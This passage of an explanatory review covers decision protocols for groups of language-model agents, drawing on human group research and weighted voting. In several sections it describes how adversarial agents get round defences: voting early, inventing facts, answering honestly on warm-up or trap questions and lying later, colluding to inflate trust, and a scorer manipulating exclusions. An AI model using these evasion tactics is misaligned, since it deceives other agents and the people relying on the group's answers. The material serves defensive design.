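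A forceful member can still persuade other members during the discussion, but they can keep their own views without openly disagreeing.

The Delphi method does away with the meeting too. Members send in anonymous estimates and comments, the organiser sends everyone a summary, and the members revise their estimates. This can go on for several rounds, after which the organiser combines the final estimates.

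How the organiser combines members' estimates also affects how much influence one member can have. Suppose four members estimate 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. Whatever number a fifth member gives, the median stays between 10% and 12%, whereas a fifth estimate of 100% would raise the mean to 28.8%. But the median does not protect against persuasive comments, which can shift the other four estimates and therefore the median.

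In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) had 227 students estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000. Eleven groups used each method, most with four to six members. In the prediction markets, students traded shares whose payout depended on the right answer, so the final price served as the group's estimate.

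| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi, two rounds | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 |

The overall differences between the methods could have been due to chance. Delphi groups did better than meetings on two of the ten questions and worse on none. Delphi was also the only method that significantly improved on a simple average of the members' first estimates. Much of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from averaging independent judgements rather than from what members tell one another afterwards.

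The experiment probably made ordinary meetings look better than they usually are. None of the students had authority over the others, and probably none had special knowledge of the questions. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse when groups have a hierarchy or members know different things. They also cite an earlier review by Rowe and Wright, in which five studies found Delphi more accurate than unstructured discussion, one found the opposite and two found a tie.

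### Hiding names and votes from language models

Delphi hides who said what and controls what members learn about one another's views. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas on four agents, running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, that answered graduate-level science questions together. At any point, an agent could vote for an existing answer or propose a new one, which restarted the voting. The agent whose answer won also wrote the final response, after reading all the other answers.

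Normally, the agents couldn't see who had written each answer or how the others had voted. The researchers then revealed either the names or the votes.

| Measure | What they revealed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's votes for its own answer | Names | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Questions on which GPT-5's answer won | Names | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Questions that ended in a tie | Names | 14.1% | 23.2% |
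| Questions on which the answer with the first vote won | Votes | 54.1% | 67.8% |

GPT-5 gained influence when the agents' names were visible, but its accuracy probably didn't justify it. Working alone, it got 84.8% of these questions right, slightly less than Gemini (85.9%) and Grok (85.4%). The agents had no memory of earlier questions, so GPT-5's influence couldn't have come from its record on them.

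Showing agents the votes already cast helped whichever answer got the first vote, much as an early answer can start a cascade when agents speak in turn. When one of GPT-5's answers got the first vote, it won 40% of the time if votes were hidden and 80% of the time if they were visible. Some agents cited an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it. An adversarial agent could exploit this by voting as early as possible.

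These comparisons measured how the agents voted, not how often the groups were right, so it isn't clear how much hiding the votes protected accuracy. Hiding more information doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, since Ji and colleagues' anonymous evidence board was no more accurate than their open committee.

### Facts that only one member knows

Private judgement doesn't help much if the members' first judgements are all wrong for the same reason. This happens in what psychologists call a hidden profile, where the facts that everyone knows favour one option, while the facts that favour a better one are scattered among the members.

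*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example with three members, two options and 11 equally convincing facts. Seven facts (a1 to a7) support option A and four (b1 to b4) support option B.

| | Member X | Member Y | Member Z | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts for A | a1, a2, a3 | a1, a4, a5 | a1, a6, a7 | 7 |
| Facts for B | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | 4 |

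Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so all three start out preferring B. If they shared everything they knew, they would have seven facts for A and four for B, and would prefer A.

In practice, discussion favours facts that several people already know, because any of them might bring those facts up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and k people know it, then:

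probability that the group hears the fact = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, the group has a 66% chance of hearing a fact that all three members know, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. On average, the discussion covers 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, so the two options seem about equal. A member who adds up all the facts they now know prefers A in 35% of cases, B in 24%, and neither in the rest. Stasser and Titus expect real discussions to be more one-sided than this, because people also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

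In one test of the idea, groups of four students chose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A. When each student saw only two of A's good points, 18% of the groups chose A, although the four members together still had all eight. The instructions had told the students that other members might have different information.

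Discussion tended to strengthen the students' first impressions. In the groups whose information favoured candidate B, B's support rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Across the experiment, when three of a group's four members started out supporting the same candidate, that candidate won in 24 of 25 groups. Seven groups chose A, the best candidate, despite the scattered information. Each had at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so no lone supporter of A won over a group.

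In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the information that only some members had. Groups of three in Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) spent more of their discussion on facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected decision quality.

A group can bring out such facts by appointing a devil's advocate, a member who has to argue against the group's favourite. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are harder to uncover. Sharing every fact doesn't guarantee a good decision, because people judge new information in favour of the option they already prefer. Other experiments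 suggest that this bias would still lead almost half of groups to choose wrongly.

Groups of language models reject correct minority answers too. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, at least one agent had the right answer on 95.5% of the science questions, but the group got only 87.4% right. On one question about which stars a telescope could measure, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that one star was too bright for the detector. The other three agents reached the wrong total, and the group chose one of their answers because its analysis looked more thorough.

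Every agent had the same question and could in principle have worked out the answer alone, so these weren't true hidden profiles. A proper test would give each agent different facts and compare the group with a single agent that had all the facts. The experimenter could then tell whether a group fails because the facts never come up or because the agents ignore them.

A protocol for AI agents can address the first of these failures more thoroughly than a human chair can. People forget what they have read, but an agent can still have its documents in its context, so the protocol can require every agent to list all the relevant facts it has before any agent names a favourite. In the example with 11 facts, this raises p to 1, and all three members see that A is ahead.

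But an adversarial agent can exploit the same rule, since the other agents can't check a fact that only one of them knows. Suppose member Z is adversarial. If it withholds a6 and a7 and invents two facts in favour of B, the full list has six facts for B and five for A. The protocol could require each agent to attach the source document for each fact, which would make invention harder but wouldn't reveal what Z had left out.

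### Rules that change who speaks

People can only contribute what they know if they speak up, and the voting rule can affect whether they do. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, recorded 94 groups of five people discussing how to divide money they would earn later in the experiment. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group and whether it decided by majority or unanimity. An equal share of the talking time would have been 20% per person.

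| Women in the group | Unanimity, average man | Unanimity, average woman | Majority, average man | Majority, average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

A woman in a group with four men spoke for 13.0% of the time under majority rule and 17.9% under unanimity. A man in a group with four women spoke for 18.3% under majority rule and 28.9% under unanimity. Unanimity therefore seems to help whichever gender is in the minority, which can make speaking time either more equal or less equal. The individual percentages are rough because each combination of rule and number of women had only six to ten groups.

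Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a unanimity rule leads people to expect that everyone should have a say. Under majority rule, a group can decide without its minority, so the minority has less reason to speak and the others have less reason to listen. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found a similar pattern in interruptions. Under majority rule, outnumbered women faced more negative interruptions and lost influence in their own eyes and in others'. Under unanimity, or when there were many women, positive interruptions exceeded negative ones.

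People who spoke more tended to be seen as more influential. After the discussion, each person named the most influential member of the group. In Karpowitz and colleagues' statistical model, the expected number of votes is proportional to e raised to 5.8 times a person's share of the talking time, so someone who spoke for 30% of the time would get about 1.8 times as many votes as someone who spoke for 20%. This doesn't prove that talking caused the influence, because people may also speak more when others already listen to them. The votes also measure perceived influence, which is not the same as changing the group's decision.

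A protocol can even out AI agents' speaking time by giving every agent the same number of tokens, without changing the voting rule. But agents with equal time can still have unequal influence, as Nilayam and colleagues found in debates with equal token limits.

It is less clear whether a unanimity rule would make agents listen more to a minority, because Cho and colleagues' comparison of voting rules didn't isolate the effect of agents knowing the rule.

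### Telling agents how to treat one another

If the voting rule affects people through the expectations it creates, a more direct test is to write such expectations into each agent's instructions. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* by adding statements about how favourably the agents regarded one another, how much they trusted one another or how they responded to one another's opinions. They didn't change who could speak, what the agents saw or how the group decided.

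In one set of debates, three agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Mixtral 8x22B answered 1,000 hard knowledge questions alone, then revised their answers twice. The table covers the questions on which they initially disagreed, and compares instructions to respond negatively to one another's opinions with instructions to respond positively.

| Result after the debate | Negative | Positive |
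|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| All three agreed on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| All three agreed on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |

Positive instructions doubled how often agents agreed on the right answer, but nearly tripled how often they agreed on a wrong one. There was no sign that the instructions made agents abandon a right answer that two of the three already shared, so most of the additional wrong agreement seems to have come from questions where the majority was wrong at first or all three answers differed. A simple vote would also have gotten some of these questions wrong, but a unanimous answer would have given readers less reason to doubt it.

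Agents usually answered factual questions most accurately when they were told nothing about their relations. In 10 of 12 combinations of team, question set and type of relation, fully positive statements led to lower accuracy than no statement. Telling the agents that their relations were neutral lowered accuracy in all 12. An instruction to treat every colleague equally might therefore reduce accuracy, even though it seems a safe way to prevent dominance.

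Positive statements were more useful where agreement was part of the goal. In a simulation of a shared fishery, agents with positive relations generally sustained the fish stock better than agents with negative ones. Whether they also did better than agents with no such statement depended on the model.

Shen and colleagues suggest that ordinary job titles may have similar effects, since people expect a reviewer to criticise and a manager to direct. A designer who calls one agent the manager may give it influence that isn't written into the protocol. The experiments didn't test this directly, because the stated relations were all mutual, so none gave one agent authority over another.

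### Removing the central figure

Another approach is to change who can see whose views. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to estimate numbers and then revise their estimates. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. In the decentralised network, people saw their contacts' estimates, and everyone had the same number of contacts. In the centralised network, everyone saw the estimate of one central person. People in the control group saw no one else's estimates.

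The decentralised groups became more accurate as their members exchanged estimates. The centralised groups didn't improve overall, although they could when the central person was very accurate.

People in the decentralised groups had equal numbers of contacts, but those with more accurate estimates had more influence. They deserved it, and they had it because they changed their estimates less, which drew the others towards them. An adversarial agent breaks this link between stubbornness and accuracy because it deliberately gives a wrong answer and never changes it.

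Later work has qualified the case against central figures. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, describe a group with one influential member as follows:

average after discussion = C × (influential member's estimate) + (1 − C) × (average of the others' estimates)

C is the influential member's share of the outcome. Suppose five people estimate 50, 60, 70, 80 and 190, which average 90, and whoever becomes influential has a 30% share. If the true answer is 100, only the person who said 190 pulls the average in the right direction, while the other four pull it further from the truth. If the true answer is 75, those four pull the average closer to it and only the fifth pulls it away.

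The share of people whose estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth therefore predicts how often a randomly chosen leader will help. In the example, this share is 20% when the answer is 100 and 80% when the answer is 75. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát argue that free discussion works like a centralised network, because talkative or persuasive people can gain a lot of influence. They found that free discussion made groups more or less accurate depending on the first estimates, while exchanging only numbers had a steadier effect.

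Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and came to a similar conclusion. Centralised influence tended to help when a few estimates were extremely high, because those estimates raise a plain average a lot but are unlikely to come from the central person. When estimates were spread more evenly around the average, decentralised groups did better.

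But a randomly chosen leader can help more often than it hurts without reducing the average error. When the true answer in the example is 75, the plain average is off by 15. Four of the five possible leaders reduce this error to between 10 and 13.75, but the fifth raises it to 27.5, so the average over all five is still 15. When the true answer is 100, the average error rises from 10 to 11. With this formula, choosing a leader at random can never lower the average error, because the few large errors cancel or outweigh any gain from the many smaller ones. To benefit on average, a group has to choose a leader who is better than a random member.

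An adversarial agent at the centre is worse than a random member because it can always choose an estimate on the wrong side. Removing the central member therefore seems more useful for guarding against sabotage than for making honest agents more accurate. This fits the results that Abedini and colleagues and Ji and colleagues got with language models.

### Do the human remedies carry over?

Copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so having them answer separately removes less error than it does with people. For numerical estimates that are equally accurate on average, the benefit of averaging depends on the correlation ρ between the agents' errors:

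number of independent estimates that the group is worth = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between agents' errors (ρ) is 0.5, five agents give as much information as 1.7 independent estimates, 21 agents give as much as 1.9, and no number of agents gives more than two. People's errors are correlated too, especially if they have the same training, so the difference is one of degree, but a human panel doesn't usually consist of five copies of the same expert. Using models from different families may make the first answers more independent, although earlier experiments suggest that mixing models doesn't reliably help by itself.

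Another difference is that anonymity lets junior staff contradict a manager without risking their careers, which AI agents don't have. The evidence on whether names influence agents is mixed. Names affected the votes in Tian and colleagues' groups, but Gong and colleagues found that agents followed a wrong draft about as often without a source as with one.

An agent may conform because its training rewarded agreement, or because the same answer appears many times in the text it reads. Hiding which agent wrote each answer wouldn't remove either cause. If repetition is the problem, it might work better to show each distinct answer once, without the number of agents that gave it. This would also stop one agent from gaining influence by repeating itself, but it would hide useful evidence when many independent agents agree.

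Designers still have good reason to borrow procedures from human groups. Among both people and AI agents, early votes can attract later ones, and a lone member with the right answer often loses to a mistaken majority. Some remedies work whatever the cause of these patterns. Hiding members' answers from one another, for example, prevents copying whether it would have come from fear, training or repetition. Decades of research on people can also help designers decide which protocols to test first.

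This argument is strongest for procedures that control what agents see, such as private first answers and hidden votes. It is weaker for procedures that depend on how members feel about speaking up or disagreeing. A unanimity rule may encourage a quiet person to talk, but an agent will normally take its turn anyway. A devil's advocate among AI agents wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings, as one can in a human group. However, when the majority is right, an agent told to argue against it behaves much like an adversarial agent, and the others may believe it. A designer can test for this by running the same group on the same questions with and without the devil's advocate, and counting both the right answers the group loses and the mistakes it corrects.

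## Can a protocol give more weight to agents that deserve it?

If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the most accurate agent. But if a protocol gives one agent more weight, an adversary can try to take over that agent or earn the extra weight itself.

### The best weights for known accuracies

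Nitzan and Paroush found the best possible weights in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the conditions. The question has two answers that are equally likely to be right beforehand, and agent i is right with probability p_i, independently of the others. The group is then right most often if it adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the heavier side, with:

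weight of agent i = log(p_i ÷ (1 − p_i))

The rule works because each vote multiplies the odds of an answer by p ÷ (1 − p), and logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. An agent that guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the other answer.

In the example, the expert's odds of being right are 9 to 1, which gives it a weight of 2.20 (using natural logarithms). The other two agents have weights of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so they can never outvote the expert. Six such agents would all have to agree to outvote it. The table shows what happens if the expert is honest and if it is adversarial and always votes for the wrong answer.

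| Rule | Expert honest | Expert adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 79.2% | 36.0% |
| Best weights | 90.0% | 0% |

The weights add 10.8 points when the expert is not adversarial and lose 36 when it is, so they are worth using only if the probability that the expert is adversarial is below 23%.

The risk is much smaller when no agent outweighs all the others together. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) considers two experts who are right 90% of the time and weaker voters who are right 60% of the time. With three weaker voters, weighted voting lets the experts win whenever they agree and the weaker voters decide when they don't. The group is then right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for equal votes and 90% for one expert alone. If one expert is adversarial, accuracy falls to 58.3% with weights and 60.5% without them, so the weights add little to the damage.

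A protocol could therefore cap each agent's weight below the combined weight of the others. In the group of three, however, the result is the same as majority voting, so the whole benefit of giving the expert more weight is lost.

The best weight for an agent also depends on the number of possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with K possible answers, an agent with accuracy p should get a weight of log((K − 1) × p ÷ (1 − p)), if mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. With more than five answers, the two weaker agents together outweigh the expert when they agree, because two independent agents would rarely make the same mistake. Adversarial agents can exploit this by choosing the same wrong answer in advance.

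Copies of one model cause a similar problem without any adversary. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the two-answer rule for groups of language models and also assumes independence. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 70% of the time and always agree. Their three votes contain no more information than one, but their weights add up to 2.54, enough to outvote the 90% expert, so the group's accuracy is 70%.

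### Estimating how accurate an agent is

A protocol can estimate an agent's accuracy from the share of its past answers that were right, but short records are unreliable. An agent that is right 60% of the time has a 4.6% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right and looking like an expert. An agent with a perfect record would receive an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the share of past answers that were right minus one half. This weight can't exceed 0.5, so five agents with 60% records, each with a weight of 0.1, can match an agent with a perfect record. The cap limits the influence of an adversary with a perfect record, but it also prevents the group from making full use of a real expert.

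Ai and colleagues estimate each agent's accuracy from how often the agents agree, without knowing any right answers. In the group of three, the expert agrees with each weaker agent on 58% of two-answer questions, while the weaker agents agree with each other on 52%. Such rates determine each agent's accuracy, provided that the agents are independent and better than chance.

They tested this on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Compared with a majority vote, the weights raised accuracy from 89.3% to 90.4% on general knowledge and from 72.2% to 73.7% on predicting which of two responses people would prefer. The best single model scored 91.0% on general knowledge, but a group without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was. The weights helped more on general-knowledge questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, raising accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%.

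The method needs no scorer, but agents can easily manipulate it by acting together. Two agents that always give the same answer would look perfectly accurate. An honest agent from another model family might look unreliable because it doesn't share the others' mistakes, even though such an agent can help protect a group.

### Credibility scores

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, update each agent's weight after every question. Agents start with a score such as 0.5. A judge rates the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The basic update is:

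new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × rating)

The learning rate η controls how fast scores change. A coordinator sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

In the main tests, three of five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. The agents ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. In nearly all combinations of model, communication structure and question set, accuracy was 5 to 51 percentage points higher when the coordinator saw the credibility scores than when it didn't. In one combination, accuracy was 7 points lower.

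On school mathematics, however, a plain majority vote did better, even though most of the voters were adversarial. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that adversarial agents sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion, so their opposition was fairly weak. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% with anywhere from one to four adversarial agents out of five, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

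Wrongly suspecting an agent does little harm at first, because its score changes gradually and it stays in the group. But the judge can blame the wrong agent repeatedly. In one logged example, the team gave the wrong answer, yet the agent whose score fell most had ended with the right one. The score of another agent, which had backed the wrong answer throughout, barely changed.

Gradual changes also help an adversary that behaves well at first. Suppose η is 0.1 and each agent contributes a fifth of the work. An agent's score then doubles from 0.5 to 1 after about 35 correct team answers, and falls back to 0.5 after about as many wrong ones. Honest agents' scores rise over the same period, so the adversary gains no lead over them, but it can attack for a long time before its weight becomes small.

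### Trust based on test questions

Abedini and colleagues tested a defence that tries to make honest agents give less weight to an adversarial one. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, this limits the adversary's share of the outcome. The system's owner asks the agents questions with known answers and scores the answer each agent gives before hearing from the others. The owner then attaches a trust score to each message and tells the agents to add up the trust scores behind each option.

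There are three versions:

- **Warm-up:** Agents answer ten test questions. Trust equals the share they get right, squared, and doesn't change afterwards.
- **Random checks:** All agents start with a trust of 0.5, and the owner updates it on a random 20% of the real questions.
- **Both:** Trust starts from the warm-up and then changes with random checks.

The table shows how often honest agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one in groups with one attacker. It includes only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. The patient attacker knew which questions were part of the warm-up and answered those correctly.

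| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Patient, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Patient, both | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Trust scores worked well against an attacker that gave wrong answers from the start, though random checks made MiniMax M2.5 more vulnerable. Against the patient attacker, which waited before giving wrong answers, frozen trust scores were far worse than no defence. Random checks after the warm-up reversed much of this harm, but with three of the five models the attack still succeeded more often than an ordinary attack on an undefended group.

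The patient attacker's success is surprising because a tally of trust should have limited it. Four honest agents that each scored 80% in the warm-up would have a combined trust of 2.56, compared with 1 for an attacker with a perfect score. The agents seem to have followed the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the trust. Having a program do the sum would prevent this, at least in the final vote.

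An honest agent with a low score still has some influence, but squaring the score sharply reduces the trust it gets. An agent that gets seven of ten test questions right has less than half the trust of one that gets all ten. Each agent also has a single score for all subjects. Abedini and colleagues point out that an attacker might want to influence only certain decisions that the test questions don't cover. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) proposes a narrower score, based on how often an agent was right in similar past debates. This would help with an agent that is good at law and bad at chemistry, but it requires known answers in every subject that matters.

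Abedini and colleagues' trust tests don't show what happens when several attackers earn trust together. With enough combined trust, such a group could win a vote even if the votes were tallied correctly.

### Leaving suspects out of the vote

A protocol can also reduce a suspected agent's weight to zero. In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the verifier labels each sentence an agent writes as true or false and assigns a confidence to each label. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the verifier's confidence over the sentences labeled false. If the score exceeds 0.3, the system corrects the agent's message and excludes its vote.

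The tests used groups of five agents with two attackers, and the agents ran on Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano or GPT-3.5-Turbo. In half of the tests, the attackers worked separately. In the rest, each attacker read the other's latest message and either supported its argument or added a new one. The table gives average accuracy across the three models and three question sets.

| Defence | Attackers work separately | Attackers cooperate |
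|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Exclusion only | 47.4% | 42.5% |
| Correction only | 64.8% | 62.7% |
| Both | 70.0% | 69.6% |

Correcting messages helped much more than excluding votes, which suggests that the attackers did most of their harm by persuading others. Correction also keeps whatever is useful in a message. With both defences, cooperation gave the attackers almost no advantage.

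This defence judges each message by its content, so an adversary can't gain influence by first building up a reputation. But the verifier has no answer key and must recognise false statements itself. If it can also write the correction, it may know enough to answer the question alone, so a fair comparison would include the verifier working alone.

Luo and colleagues report that the verifier caught more than 70% of attackers, but this figure doesn't count the honest agents it wrongly flagged. Such errors could be common because one doubtful sentence is enough to exclude a message. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of true sentences with enough confidence to trigger exclusion, an honest message of three sentences has a 14% chance of being excluded, and one of ten sentences has a 40% chance.

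The cost of a wrong exclusion depends on who remains. Take four honest agents that are each right 70% of the time and one adversarial agent, with a coin toss to break ties:

| Agent excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.2% |
| Adversarial agent | 78.4% |
| An honest agent | 56.4% |

Excluding one suspect improves this group's accuracy only if the suspicion is right more than 40% of the time. If all five agents are honest, excluding any one of them lowers accuracy from 83.7% to 78.4%.

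Wrongly excluding an agent does more harm when the exclusion is permanent. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against attackers that praise one another, gang up on one agent or reject everything outsiders say. It records which agents support or question which others, gives suspects trap questions, and permanently blocks outgoing messages from those that fail. The defence's average detection accuracy was 71% to 88%, depending on the attack and the model.

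The trap questions matter because honest agents can behave like conspirators. Four agents with the right answer may support one another and all question the saboteur, which is the pattern the system is designed to detect. In one comparison, adding trap questions raised detection accuracy from 63.4% to 83.2%. An adversary that recognises a trap question could still answer it honestly, as the patient attacker did in the warm-up.

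### Weighting by stated confidence

It seems simpler to weight each agent's answer by how sure the agent says it is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called ReConcile that does this. It first adjusts the stated confidence levels, because different models use confidence scales differently, and then picks the answer with the largest total weight.

Without such an adjustment, the rule gives more weight to agents that claim more confidence. Suppose four honest agents each report 70% confidence in the right answer, and an adversarial agent claims 99% confidence in the wrong one. If the protocol treats these figures as accuracies, the honest agents have a combined weight of 3.39 and the adversarial agent has 4.60. The adversarial agent would win with any claim above about 97%, and it faces no penalty for claiming that much.

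Honest agents can cause the same problem because language models are often overconfident. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) therefore calibrates the scores, adjusting them so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* instead trains agents to state accurate confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. It also trains them to use one another's scores, since agents may ignore even accurate ones.

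Training can't help with an outsider's agent that intends to mislead. Calibration can, but it requires a record of the agent's right and wrong answers, so the protocol can no longer use stated confidence in place of past performance. An agent could also get around calibration by reporting its confidence accurately until it has a good record and then lying once.

### Who scores the scorer?

One objection to all these methods is that they move influence from the agents to whoever scores them. Suppose five honest agents are each right 70% of the time, and a dishonest scorer can exclude up to three of them after seeing their votes, the maximum Luo and colleagues allow per round. If two or more agents are wrong, the scorer can make the wrong answer win. If only one is wrong, it can force a tie. With ties broken at random, the group's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 34.8%, whereas replacing one honest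 agent with an adversarial voter would lower it only to 65.2%.

An honest scorer can also do serious harm by making mistakes. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as judge, their best system's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. They acknowledge that if a system needs a much stronger judge, it may be better to have the judge do the task directly.

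Some designs limit the scorer's power. If the scorer must set the weights before a question is asked, it can't choose whom to exclude after seeing the votes. Several scorers can also share the job. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges of varying ability who each estimate how accurate the experts are and score them accordingly. A panel of judges helps most when its members make different mistakes.

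A better solution is available for tasks with an objective check, because the score no longer depends on anyone's opinion. For code, the system can run tests, which anyone can rerun to verify the result. Showing the tests to a judge isn't enough. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' programming experiment, the judge had the tests and a reference solution but still often accepted wrong programs. On a sample of 50 problems, groups with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%, while a single agent solved 32% before any communication.

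Running the tests avoids that mistake, but whoever writes the tests still has influence. An adversarial agent must not be able to choose or change them. The tests must also cover the faults that matter, because a program can pass every test and still contain a harmful function that none of them covers.

If the group can reliably test answers to a question, it can use one that passes and doesn't need weights. Weights are more useful when the group can check some answers but not the one it needs now, as with forecasts whose outcomes it will learn later. An adversary can then be honest on the questions it expects the group to check. Random checks make this harder, but they are less effective against an adversary that rarely lies. If the group checks a random 20% of answers, an agent that lies ten times has an 11% chance of going undetected, while one that lies only once, on the question that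 matters most, has an 80% chance.
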